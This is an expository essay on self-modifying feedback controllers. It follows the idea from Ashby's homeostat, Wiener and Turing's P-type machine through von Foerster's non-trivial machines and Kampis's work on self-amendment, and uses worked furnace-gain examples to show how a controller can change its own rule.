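# Self-modifying controllers: how a feedback system can change its own rule

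## Rules, feedback and the parts of a self-modifying controller

A self-modifying controller is a device or program that steers a process by feedback and uses what it measures while running to change its own steering rule. An ordinary thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heater by a rule fixed at the factory. A thermostat that recorded how far the room overshot its target temperature each evening and adjusted its switching point accordingly would be a simple self-modifying controller. The same arrangement appears in autopilots, neural networks and programs that edit their own source code.

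The idea of a self-modifying controller is about as old as the general theory of feedback. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical device that changed its own settings when its readings went out of bounds. According to *Methods of Adaptive Control*, Ashby took the word "adaptive" from biologists. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the term's first engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The demand came from aviation, because a fast aircraft meets such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with constant settings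 works well in only a small part of it. Honeywell had flown an adaptive autopilot on an F-94C jet by 1959, and tests on the X-15 rocket plane and the F-101A began in the summer of 1961, according to Åström (2020) in *Adaptive Control*.

In the same years, Bernard Widrow and others began using much the same adjustment rule to train machines that sort patterns. Annaswamy and Fradkov count Widrow's filters among the foundations of neural networks. Present-day self-modifying controllers include networks that alter their own weights while running and AI agents that rewrite their own code.

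### State, rule and parameter

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines a state as any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. To predict what a system will do next, the description of its state must include enough variables. In Ashby's example, an experimenter draws a 40 cm pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its position every quarter-second as 30°, 10° and −24°. But if the experimenter releases the same pendulum from 10°, it is at +3° a quarter-second later, not −24°. The angle alone does not determine the next position, but the angle and angular velocity together do. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008) likewise defines the state as the set of variables that completely characterises a system's motion for the purpose of predicting its future.

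A system's state is the set of values that, together with its rule and current input, determines what it does next. The rule is the function that maps the current state and input to the next state and output. The system is recursive because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

Many machines can follow more than one rule. Ashby imagines a machine with a three-position switch, where each position gives a different table of which state follows which. The switch position is a parameter, a number or setting inside the rule that stays constant while the machine applies the rule. In the equation n′ = n + a, where n′ is the next value of n, a is the parameter. By Ashby's test, a symbol that appears only on the right side of the equations must be a parameter, because the equations give no next value for it.

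The word "change" therefore has two meanings for such a machine, and Ashby insists on distinguishing them. The machine's behaviour is its movement from state to state under a constant setting, while a move from one setting to another changes its way of behaving. In Ashby's account, the second kind of change happens "at the whim of the experimenter or some other outside factor". In a self-modifying controller, the factor that changes the setting is part of the machine.

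### A loop that works until a wire is swapped

In feedback, two connected systems influence each other. The classic example is the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls flies apart, and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows, and the balls come back together. Engineers call the process under control the plant, such as an engine, a furnace or an aircraft. The controller measures the plant and acts on it to keep it near a target. The plant and controller form a closed loop when they are connected so that each one's output is the other's input. The loop is stable if small disturbances die away instead of growing. Feedback does not guarantee stability, and Åström and Murray warn that it can itself produce oscillation or runaway.

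A plant with a single variable is enough to show both outcomes. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which a furnace is off its target at step t, and suppose that without control the error grows by a fifth at every step. The controller applies a correction u(t), and b stands for the strength and direction of the correction's effect:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t)

The controller's rule is u(t) = −0.5x(t), so it pushes against the error with half the error's size. The number 0.5 is its gain. Putting the rule into the plant's equation gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.5b)·x(t). With b = 1 the loop multiplies the error by 0.7 at each step, and an error of 10 degrees shrinks to about 0.3 in ten steps. Now suppose that an electrician swaps two wires and b becomes −1. The loop multiplies the error by 1.7, and after ten steps the same 10 degrees have become about 2,000. With the controller switched off altogether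 they would have become 62. (A real furnace would have melted or hit some limit long before, but the direction is clear.)

A fixed controller can still be robust. With its gain of 0.5, this one keeps the loop stable for any b between 0.4 and 4.4, an elevenfold range. This tolerance is a large part of why simple controllers work so well. Åström and Murray report that more than 95% of industrial control problems are solved with one standard type, the PID controller, which computes a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

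Replacing 0.5 with another constant gain would not solve the problem of the swapped wires. With gain k, the loop is stable when 1.2 − bk lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between 0.2 and 2.2 for b = 1, and between −2.2 and −0.2 for b = −1. The ranges do not overlap, so no constant gain works in both cases. Designers of the early autopilots knew this limit. Åström quotes H. Schuck of Honeywell explaining in 1959 that, with high enough gain, the aircraft would respond as desired however effective the elevator was, so long as its effect was finite "and has the right direction". A controller that can change its gain can recover from the reversal if it has a mechanism that makes the right change.

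### Two coupled equations

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener distinguished simple feedback from learning. In the simple feedback of control engineers, the results of past performance serve only as numbers for correcting the next action. If the results can change the general method of performance, Wiener thought the process could be called learning. One example already in service was a telephone exchange by the Dutch firm Philips, which recorded the numbers a subscriber called often and gave those calls more direct connections. Wartime anti-aircraft predictors worked out where an aeroplane would be when the shell arrived, using fixed statistics about how such planes fly, or a few sets of statistics that the gunner could switch between. Wiener proposed a gun that would gather statistics from the target's own flight and use them to rebuild its aiming rule. As far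 as he knew, nobody had yet built one. Rebuilding the rule would also be much slower than aiming, because it needs a long stretch of observed flight.

Both machines fit one pair of equations:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), θ(t))

θ(t+1) = G(θ(t), x(t))

F is the ordinary rule, which here describes the whole closed loop. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the controller's adjustable settings, and G is the update rule, which produces the next settings from the present ones and from the state. For the furnace, θ is the gain and F(x, θ) = (1.2 − bθ)x. A fixed controller is the special case in which G hands back θ unchanged. (The engineering literature uses θ for two things. In the survey by Annaswamy and Fradkov it is the controller's setting in one equation and an unknown constant of the plant in another. In the pair above it is always the controller's.)

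Because G takes x as an input, the change in θ depends on information about the furnace or the controller. A timer that raised the gain every day at noon would also change θ, but without using any such information. Self-referential feedback is information about a system's own states, performance or rule that returns to it as input. Self-modification is a change in the rule that the system's own operation brings about. Ashby has an exercise on self-referential feedback in which a machine has a lamp among its outputs and a photocell among its inputs. When a mirror is placed in front of the machine, its output starts to reach its input.

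The pair of equations does not require numbers, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* works through an example using only tables. Machine R has four states, a to d, and three possible rules; machine S has two states, e and f, and four possible rules. Each machine's state selects the other's rule. Starting at (a, e), the pair goes to (d, f), then to (b, f), and then alternates between those last two. R thus changes its own rule through S. It uses its third rule for one step, while its starting state helps move S from e to f. The new state of S then switches R to its first rule, which R keeps from then on.

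### Choosing an update rule for the furnace

For the furnace with the swapped wires, the obvious update rule of reversing the sign of the gain whenever the error exceeds 20 degrees does not work. By step 3 the gain has the right sign and the error is about to fall, but it is still above 20 degrees, so the update rule reverses the gain again. From then on the loop alternates between multiplying the error by 0.7 and by 1.7. The product is 1.19, so the error grows by 19% every two steps.

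One fix is to have the update rule also multiply the limit by four at each reversal. θ then holds two numbers, the gain and the limit. After the first reversal, the limit is 80, and the error peaks at 49 and then dies away.

| Step | Fixed gain, b = 1 | Fixed gain, b = −1 | Reverse above 20, b = −1 | Reverse and raise the limit, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
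| 2 | 4.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 83.5 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 142.0 | 58.5 | 24.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 241.4 | 40.9 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 410.3 | 69.6 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 697.6 | 48.7 | 8.3 |

The controllers in the last two columns have the same plant, the same sensor and the same two gains to choose from, and differ only in the condition for making a change. The repair also has a drawback, because if someone later corrects the wiring, the error must climb past 80 degrees before the controller reacts.

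### The parts

Any system of this kind has five parts, and most of the ways in which one can fail belong to one of them.

- Something it senses of itself. The furnace controller has only the size of the error. Wiener's gun would have had a record of the target's flight, and other systems measure their own settings or read their own code.
- A trigger. Here it is a limit, so that long stretches pass with no change at all. Many adaptive controllers have no threshold and adjust a little at every moment.
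- A way of producing the new rule. Reversing a sign is about the simplest there is. Others draw new settings at random, compute them from a model of the plant, or write new program text.
- An evaluator, meaning whatever decides whether the changed rule is better and should be kept. The furnace controller barely has one: a new gain stays in force unless the error reaches the next limit.
- Whatever stays fixed while the rest changes.

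CIO Wiki's *Adaptive Control* uses a definition from Britannica that has three functions instead of five: identification, decision and modification. These correspond fairly well to the first three parts. The definition includes a comparison of present performance with the optimum, but only before the change, as a reason for making it. It has no separate check afterwards on whether the change helped. The first of the two furnace rules shows why such a check might be useful. It made the right change at step 3 and undid it one step later because it could not distinguish a large error that was shrinking from one that was growing.

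The fixed part is easy to overlook because it does nothing visible. In the furnace controller, it includes the update rule itself, the factor of four, and the restriction to gains of 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the fault is a worn heater rather than swapped wires, so that b drops from 1 to 0.2. The loop then multiplies the error by 1.1 with one gain and by 1.3 with the other. The controller will keep reversing its gain at ever higher limits while the error grows, although a gain of 5 would reduce the multiplier to 0.2. Its measurements are correct and its trigger fires as designed, but its update rule cannot produce that gain. A richer G could produce it but would still have a limited range. Ashby took this point to its conclusion in 1962. He argued, as *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises, that a rule that depends on the system's own state is a different rule from the one first supposed, and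 that this rule does not change.

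## Can a machine change its own rule?

Ashby's point leads to the conclusion that no machine can change its own rule. The mathematician Alan Turing had accepted this conclusion in 1948 and went on talking about self-modifying machines anyway. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A machine's rule defines the machine, so a different rule means a different machine.
2. If something changes the rule, that something is either inside the machine or outside it.
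3. If it is inside, it belongs to the machine's state. One larger rule then covers both the old behaviour and the change, and this larger rule stays the same throughout.
4. If it is outside, the machine did not change itself. Something else changed it.

Most of the weight rests on the claim about inside causes, and the pair of equations for a self-modifying controller shows why it holds. F produces the next x, and G produces the next setting θ. Let s stand for x and θ taken together, and define a single function H that does both jobs at once:

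H(x, θ) = (F(x, θ), G(θ, x))

s(t+1) = H(s(t))

θ still changes from step to step, but so does x, and nobody takes a change in x for a change of rule.

For the furnace with the swapped wires, s is a list of three numbers: the error, the gain and the limit. H multiplies the error by the sum of 1.2 and the gain. If the old error was above the limit, H also reverses the sign of the gain and multiplies the limit by four. Starting from (10, 0.5, 20), H gives (17, 0.5, 20), then (28.9, 0.5, 20), then (49.1, −0.5, 80), then (34.4, −0.5, 80). The same description of H covers every step, even though the gain changes sign.

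When an engineer turns the gain dial by hand, the change has an outside cause. If the engineer is counted as part of the machine, then, as *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* points out, the result is a bigger system that still has one unchanging rule.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing argued that the relation between a machine's possible configurations at one moment and the next describes the machine completely. This relation is an abstraction and cannot change over time, so he called talk of a machine modifying itself "a nonsensical form of phraseology", though "convenient".

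In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) made the same case about organisation, his word for a machine's rule. He compared it to Newton's law of gravitation, in which force falls with the square of the distance. If the power were 2 at one range and something else at another, there would still be one unchanging law for all distances, with a more complicated formula.

Drawing new settings at random does not avoid this problem, because the source of random numbers is either part of the machine, and so part of its state, or an outside cause. Ashby's homeostat reset its connections at random when its readings left their limits. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's essay, explains that for Ashby the novelty came entirely from an upper level of the machine acting on a lower one, not from any innate capacity for autonomous change.

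This argument seems logically sound, but it uses no facts about any particular machine. It holds equally for a thermostat that never changes its switching point and for one that corrects it every evening, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. An engineer choosing between the two still needs a way to describe the difference.

### The whole is fixed and a part changes

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) took up an old dispute between those who held that living organisms are strictly determinate and those who held that they are capable of spontaneous change. He thought both views could be right.

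His example is an isolated machine with three variables, A, B and S. A and B vary continuously. S has only two values and jumps between them when A and B reach certain combinations, which he called critical states. One can picture the machine's possible states as two sheets of paper, one above the other, one for each value of S. A point representing the machine's present state moves along a curve on the lower sheet until it meets a critical state, then jumps to the upper sheet and continues from there. Only one path leads out of any point, so the machine as a whole is determinate.

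Suppose an observer records only A and B. From the same starting values, the machine sometimes follows one path and sometimes another, because the two sheets carry different curves. After enough trials, the observer will have two complete maps of the machine's behaviour. With more hidden variables like S, there would be more maps, up to one for every combination of their values. To an observer without access to S, the switch from one map to the other will look spontaneous. The school of strict determination is therefore right about all three variables together, while the other school is right about A and B alone.

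The furnace works in the same way. Someone who watches only the error will see 10 degrees become 17 on one occasion and 7 on another, depending on the gain. The error alone does not determine the next error, just as the pendulum's angle alone did not determine its next position. But the pendulum's angular velocity varies all the time, so an observer who leaves it out can predict nothing, while the furnace's gain stays constant for long stretches, and during each stretch the error follows a definite rule of its own. "The rule changed" therefore accurately describes what happened to the error, even though H did not change.

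Ashby also proved a converse, that an isolated machine with several characteristic ways of behaving must contain hidden variables that change by jumps. Such variables are common. An electric fuse has a low resistance until the current reaches a certain strength, and then its resistance becomes very high. A piece of rubber pulls in proportion to its length until it snaps and stops pulling. Ashby observed that a machine that "breaks" has generally reached a critical state of this kind. A circuit that blows its own fuse has therefore modified itself in the same sense as a controller that corrects its gain, so self-modification in this sense is easy to achieve but not necessarily useful.

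Ashby did not retract any of this in his 1962 essay. He allowed that a machine can appear to organise itself when it is coupled to a second machine, and that it can then be self-organising "within the whole". The main difference between the two texts is what counts as the machine.

Turing kept the "nonsensical" phrase for a slightly different reason. He proposed dividing a machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones, and regarding the machine as unaltered as long as it performs only normal ones. He was thinking of computers like the ACE, then being designed, which would keep its instruction tables in the same kind of storage as its data. When the computer's own operations altered the stored instructions, people would naturally say that it had modified itself. Both Ashby's and Turing's divisions depend on someone choosing where to draw the line, which Ashby based on what an observer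 can see and Turing on what the storage is for.

In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen argue that whether it makes sense to call a system self-organising depends on the observer's purpose, the aspects the observer selects and the level of description. The same system can look self-organising at one level of detail and self-disorganising at another.

### Where to draw the line

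That need not make the line between rule and state arbitrary. At least two features of a machine affect how useful it is to treat some of its values as a rule and the others as a state.

Whether a change matters to an observer depends on the time scale of the observation. In Ashby's example, an experimenter studying a bee's flights in search of honey ignores each wing stroke as too fast to matter, and ignores the bee's aging by an hour as too slow. Very slow changes are treated as constants. The span of observation also determines whether a change looks like a jump. Ashby drew the curve tanh t, which climbs from −1 to +1 around t = 0. It looks like a smooth slope when plotted from t = −2 to t = 2, but like a vertical step when plotted from t = −40 to t = 40.

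The two furnace controllers fall on opposite sides of this criterion. The one that raises its limit changes its gain once in eight steps, so we can sensibly say that the error followed one rule before the change and another afterwards. The one with a constant limit eventually reverses its gain at every step. A single rule, growth of 19% every two steps, describes its error better than a change of rule at each step, though both descriptions are possible.

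The other feature is the range of settings that the machine can reach without outside help. A controller whose dial has a hundred positions but no mechanism to turn it has only one setting for the purpose of self-modification. Turing used a similar idea to explain how interference modifies a machine. If we ignore the configurations that a machine cannot reach from its starting point without interference, the rest form a different, smaller machine. Interference can move the original machine from one of these smaller machines to another.

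Self-modification is better measured by the number of different rules the observed part can come to follow than by the number of settings. The furnace controller that raises its limit can reach infinitely many settings, since the limit can go from 20 to 80, to 320 and so on. But these settings include only two gains, so the error can develop in only two ways between one reversal and the next. Counting rules also makes self-modification a matter of degree.

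### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked, put this idea in a form that makes counting easy. In his essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003), he calls a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. A machine that adds 2 to every number is trivial because it will always return 7 when given 5, even after a million years.

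A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, z, and two functions instead of one:

output = f(input, z)

next z = g(input, z)

Von Foerster called f the driving function and g the state function. For each value of z, the driving function is an ordinary table of inputs and outputs, which is why he said that "whenever z changes, the machine becomes a different trivial machine". His z corresponds to θ, and his g is an update rule.

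He worked through an example with an animal in a Y-shaped maze. A left turn leads to a shock and a right turn to food. The animal has eight internal states. Food leaves its state unchanged, and a shock moves the animal to the next state.

| Internal state | Turn at the fork | Next state after a shock | Shocks before it always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | left | 3 | 3 |
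| 3 | left | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | left | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | right | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | right | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | right | 1 | 0 |

An animal that starts in state 3 turns left, gets a shock, turns left again, gets another shock, and from then on always turns right. An experimenter who does not know the starting state can only give probabilities. If all eight states are equally likely, the chance of a right turn is 4 in 8 on the first trial, 5 in 8 on the second, and so on up to certainty on the fifth. On a graph, this would look like a learning curve. The changing probabilities follow from two tables that never change, although a statistical theory of learning, von Foerster noted, would start from the probabilities themselves. If the experimenter now moved the food to the left arm, an animal in state 5 would get four shocks, arrive in state 1 and turn left from then on.

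Experimenters say that an animal has "reached criterion" when it reliably gives the right response. Von Foerster interpreted this to mean that the experimenter has turned a non-trivial machine into a trivial one.

The number of possible machines grows very fast as inputs are added. A trivial machine with one two-valued input and one two-valued output can follow any of 4 tables. With two such inputs there are 16 tables, with three 256, and with four 65,536. A non-trivial machine can have a different table for each internal state. If it has as many internal states as there are tables, there are 256 possible driving functions for one input, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for two, and about 10⁶¹⁶ for three.

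Von Foerster's favourite illustration was a machine that replaces each of four letters with another. If it is trivial, there are 24 ways of scrambling the letters, and four trials are enough to find out which one it uses. If it has 24 internal states, there are 4⁹⁶, or about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷, possible driving functions. Someone testing one every microsecond since the world began would still not have finished. This formula lets a state send two letters to the same one. If every state had to send each letter to a different one, there would be 24²⁴, or about 1.3 × 10³³, possibilities, which is still too many to test. Ashby once gave his graduate students a small box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states and asked them to work out its rule. Von Foerster remembered finding them still at it at six in the morning, "pale and green".

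These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because testing candidates one at a time is a very bad method. The driving function with 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ possibilities is a table with 96 entries. An experimenter who could set and read the internal state would fill it in with 96 trials and get the state function from the same trials. Most of the difficulty comes from z being hidden. Glanville (2003) points out in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air* that an observer who has to stay outside the box may have a model that has predicted every output so far, but can never be certain that the behaviour will not change tomorrow. A machine with a constant rule can therefore keep surprising people indefinitely, so surprise is poor evidence that a rule has changed.

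Von Foerster also considered machines one level up, which he called finite function machines. Such a machine produces new functions as it runs, including a new state function, so its update rule changes. Something has to produce these functions, and in his equations a pair of fixed higher-order functions does this. He observed that a trivial machine on the upper level is equivalent to a non-trivial machine on the lower one. One can therefore describe the same device as following a constant rule or as changing its rule, depending on the level, and adding a level puts a new fixed rule at the top.

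### The interpreter that stays the same

The theoretical biologist George Kampis followed this regress down through an actual computer. Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, starts from ordinary recursive programs. In a weak sense every one of them modifies itself, because what it does at one step depends on the result of the step before. But Kampis argues that for every finite recursive program there is an equivalent "straight" one, a list of elementary operations that someone could write out in advance. (This needs a qualification, since it works only where one can say beforehand how many steps the program will take.)

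A program in LISP, a language that stores programs as lists, can edit its own text while it is running. It does not change the interpreter, the software that translates LISP instructions into machine code. Someone could write a language whose programs also alter the interpreter and then the operating system, but they would eventually reach the processor chip, which carries out machine instructions as its makers built it to. Some level must stay fixed, or nothing could execute the program. Kampis therefore calls all self-modification by algorithm partial, and he attributes the limit to the separation of software from hardware.

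How much a fixed part limits a self-modifying controller depends on which part is fixed. The furnace controller's fixed part restricts it to two gains, which makes it useless with a worn heater. A general-purpose processor with enough memory can run any program, so the fixed chip doesn't exclude any rule that a computer could follow. A program that rewrites itself on such a chip can therefore reach about as many rules as any computer could.

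Kampis's other example is Nomic, a game invented by the philosopher Peter Suber in which a move consists of proposing a change to the rules. It begins with 29 rules, including rules on how many votes a change needs and how a player wins. Some are harder to amend than others, but the players can change that too. They could turn Nomic into Monopoly by voting to add a board, dice and property cards and to abolish everything else.

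The game easily leads to paradoxes. Suppose one chamber of players decides that the other must in future decide by 6 votes to 3 instead of 5 to 4, and the second chamber has to approve the change. The second chamber rejects it by 5 to 4. Whether the rejection counts depends on whether the old or the new rule applied to that vote, but the vote was supposed to settle which rule applies.

As Kampis says, the changes to Nomic's rules come from outside, because the players make them. The game is therefore not complete self-modification, even though after enough moves none of the original rules may be left. He asks whether anyone could write an opening set of rules that would carry out every later change on its own, even after the original rules had gone.

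### Chemistry as a possible exception

Kampis thinks chemistry does something like this. He uses the term "component-system" for a system that keeps producing new components for itself, as a mixture of large molecules does when they react. A new molecule can react with the old ones and change what they do. The molecules are then like Nomic rules that carry themselves out without players.

If he is right, this undermines the larger-rule argument's assumption that the possible values of x and θ can be specified first, as defining H requires. Kampis proposes instead to write down a component-system's current state, then its next state, and to collect these into a set of states only at the end. He borrows the chemist Otto Rössler's phrase "privileged zero" for components that do not exist yet. Such components have no amount at all, unlike the current in a switched-off circuit, which has a value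 of zero.

Kampis's worked example is the virus φX174, in which one stretch of DNA can code for more than one protein. The chemistry of the infected cell controls where the reading of the DNA starts, which determines the protein the cell makes. Kampis calls the window through which a system reads its information a reading frame. In a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the reading frame is the code that connects the marks on the tape with the read/write head. This code is part of the machine's design and never changes. In the cell, the reading frame shifts depending on molecules that the cell itself has made, and each new molecule can create new ways of reading the old ones.

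A larger Turing machine can simulate the virus if it has both of the virus's reading frames and a rule for switching between them, and a third frame can be added if one turns up. Kampis considers this "super-Turing-Machine" and grants that it can be extended to include any frame that somebody has named. But he argues that an algorithm has a bounded set of reading frames, whereas a self-modifying system has an unbounded one. However many frames the machine contains, one more chemical reaction can add another to the system.

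The answer does not seem sufficient. A finite rule can produce an unbounded set, as the furnace controller does when it multiplies its limit by four each time. A program can represent molecules as strings of any length and use a few constant rules to work out how any two react, even if those strings have never occurred before. Kampis himself mentions simulations in which molecules act as operators that rewrite one another, one of which he built with M. Vargyas. To rule out a larger machine, he needs the stronger premise that no finite rule generates the frames. He asserts this when he asks the reader to agree that the context that selects a reading is never finitely definable, but the example of a virus with a handful of overlapping genes cannot establish it. And if molecules obey constant physical laws, those laws are the larger rule.

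The laws of physics would be a very inconvenient rule to use for a cell. Nobody can calculate from them which molecules a cell will be making after a thousand generations, or even list the candidates. In practice, a chemist has to let the reactions run, see what they produce, and describe the new rules once they exist.

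## Random change triggered by failure

The simplest self-modifying controller keeps each rule until some measured quantity crosses a limit, then draws a new rule at random and carries on. It needs a supply of different rules and a signal of failure, but no model of the plant and no way of working out which change would help.

Turing described a machine of this kind in 1948, in the same report that called talk of self-modification nonsensical. His P-type machine follows a table that gives an action for each situation, but most entries start blank. When the machine reaches a situation with a blank entry, it picks an action at random, writes it in tentatively and carries it out. The machine has two inputs that Turing called pain and pleasure. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. He hoped that a teacher who used the two signals well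 could make wrong behaviour rare.

Both signals act on every tentative entry at once, so their timing matters. Suppose ten situations each need one of two actions. If the teacher waits until the machine has met all ten and sends pain unless every action is right, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and every failure erases the correct entries along with the wrong ones. If the teacher reacts after each entry, an entry takes two attempts on average, and the whole table takes about 20. Turing trained a P-type machine, on paper, into a general-purpose computer, but he found his technique disappointing because it was unlike the way children are taught. He first ran the machine for a long time under continuous pain and watched thousands of moves to work out what its internal situations were.

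### The homeostat

Ashby's homeostat applied the same idea to electrical feedback. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that can swing to either side of a central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water between two electrodes and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle. The unit turns this voltage into a current proportional to the angle and sends it to coils at all four magnets, including its own. The coils turn the magnets, the new angles change the currents, and so on.

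Before a current reaches its coil, one component sets the current's direction and another sets the fraction that gets through. These settings determine whether the magnets come to rest at the centre or move away from it. They can be set by hand or by a stepping switch, a rotary switch that moves from one contact to the next. Each of the four units has one switch with 25 positions, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The component values at those positions came from a published table of random numbers.

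A unit's switch moves only when its magnet has swung about 45° from the centre, because the current is too weak to close a relay before then. While the relay is closed, the switch moves to its next position every two or three seconds. When the magnet swings back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. In the pair of equations for a self-modifying controller, x is the four angles (and their speeds, if the magnets have much inertia) and θ is the four switch positions. G changes θ only when an angle has passed its limit. The random numbers were drawn before the machine ran, and from then on the switches went through the same positions in the same order.

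Ashby called this way of reaching stability ultrastability. An ultrastable system rejects any setting that drives one of its variables to a limit and keeps the first setting that does not. In an animal, the relevant variables are the essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. The four angles represent them in the homeostat.

### Reversals, a glass fibre and a trainer

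The simplest test used one unit feeding back into itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between output and input, which was equivalent to swapping the furnace's wires. The magnet moved away from the centre and passed its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. After a second reversal, three settings failed and the fourth worked. Any setting with a negative sign would have worked, and half the settings were negative, so each reversal should take about two trials on average. With two units connected, the first reversal took one change of setting and the second took three.

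Ashby also tested the machine with complications that nobody had thought of when it was built. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made a stable group of three units unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the group became unstable again, so the new setting's stability had depended on the fibre. In another run, he reversed one connection from time to time. The second setting the switch reached was stable with the connection either way round, and the switch stayed there through all the later reversals.

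In the training experiment, Ashby acted as the trainer. He pushed magnet 1, and if magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he punished it by forcing magnet 3 past its limit. Magnet 2 moved in the same direction on the first two tests, and each punishment advanced the switches to a new setting. On the third, fourth and fifth tests, it moved in the opposite direction. Forcing magnet 3 past its limit serves the same purpose as Turing's pain signal. No separate pleasure signal is needed, because a setting that isn't punished stays in place. The homeostat's own limits apply only to how far a magnet swings, so it was Ashby who imposed the requirement that the two magnets move in opposite directions.

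### The autopilot wired backwards

Ashby used a thought experiment about an aeroplane to explain what ultrastability adds to ordinary stability. An autopilot can keep a plane level only if it is connected in the right direction to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the plane. If it is connected in reverse, it will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will keep doing so. A homeostat with a gyroscope, connected the same way, would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll passed a limit, the homeostat's switches would start changing its settings, and the first suitable setting would bring the plane level again. Ashby admitted that the homeostat was not well suited to flying.

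This method appeals to designers because they have to get so little right in advance. By Ashby's count, a designer must correctly adjust at least a thousand parameters to make a linear system of a thousand variables stable, but needs to specify only about six things for an ultrastable system of that size. A designer could connect an ultrastable autopilot to a plane's ailerons at random, but the plane would have to survive the wrong settings until the autopilot found one that worked.

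The limits must therefore lie well inside the point of no return. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how a variable can be essential if it can go out of bounds without causing death. Ashby's answer was that the change of setting must start before the variable reaches its fatal value. This resolves the problem with the definition, but it means the method works only when some warning precedes the danger. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a powerful spring, which would be released if the machine reached a certain harmless-looking position. Nothing in the machine would steer it away from that position. He thought animals had the same weakness, which is why traps and tasteless poisons work. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. She had broken and dislocated an arm without complaint, and her mother had found her leaning against a hot stove.

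A trial can also be too short or too long. The furnace controller with the constant limit discarded a working gain after one step, when the error needed three to get back under 20 degrees. But waiting much longer gives a bad gain time to do more damage. Ashby saw the same conflict in the homeostat and in animals, and the pause of two or three seconds between switch movements was his compromise. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), which applies ultrastability to a neural memory, warns that the main hazard in such designs is a related mistake, driving the slow changes of structure with the signal that governs the fast adjustments.

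### What the search costs

Suppose the furnace controller draws k in u(t) = −k·x(t) uniformly from −4 to 4. Whichever way the wires are connected, the stable gains fill a range of width 2 out of 8, so each draw has a one in four chance of stabilising the loop. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/p, so the controller needs four on average. About 6% of searches will need more than ten.

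The same search also succeeds with the worn heater, where the controller that could only reverse its sign failed. With b = 0.2, every k between 1 and 4 works, and three eighths of the draws fall in that range.

The search takes four trials on average, so three gains fail before one succeeds. A failing gain multiplies the error by about 2.5 per step, taking the geometric mean over all the failing gains. If the controller holds each gain for three steps, three failures together multiply the error by roughly 3,600. The homeostat could withstand such runaways because its magnets could only swing so far, but a furnace or an aeroplane usually could not.

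Suppose a plant has ten such loops, each with its own gain to find. It matters a great deal whether a loop that has found a good gain can keep it while the others keep searching.

| Arrangement of the ten loops | Expected rounds of drawing |
|---|---|
| All ten gains must be right in the same round | 1,048,576 |
| Loops search one after another, each keeping its success | 40 |
| Loops search at the same time, each keeping its success | about 11 |

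The first figure, 4¹⁰, is about a million, and Ashby wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". His example had a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them have to succeed in the same second, the expected wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they succeed one after another, it is 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. (Ashby printed "about 8 minutes", apparently because he multiplied by a half instead of dividing by it, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) He compared this with a crystal growing in a solution, which can form because each molecule that lands correctly stays there, so billions of molecules don't have to fall into place at the same moment.

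Finding one setting that suits many environments is just as slow. If a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and each trial takes a tenth of a second, then finding a setting that suits twenty environments will take about 3.2 billion centuries.

### Partly independent parts

Ashby concluded that a brain could not work as one large homeostat. He proposed dividing the system into ultrastable parts that are mostly independent of one another. G. Parker's experiment on a sea anemone illustrates complete independence. Parker fed the anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating food with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side took only the food. When Parker moved to the other side, the anemone accepted the paper again, and the tentacles there had to learn from the beginning.

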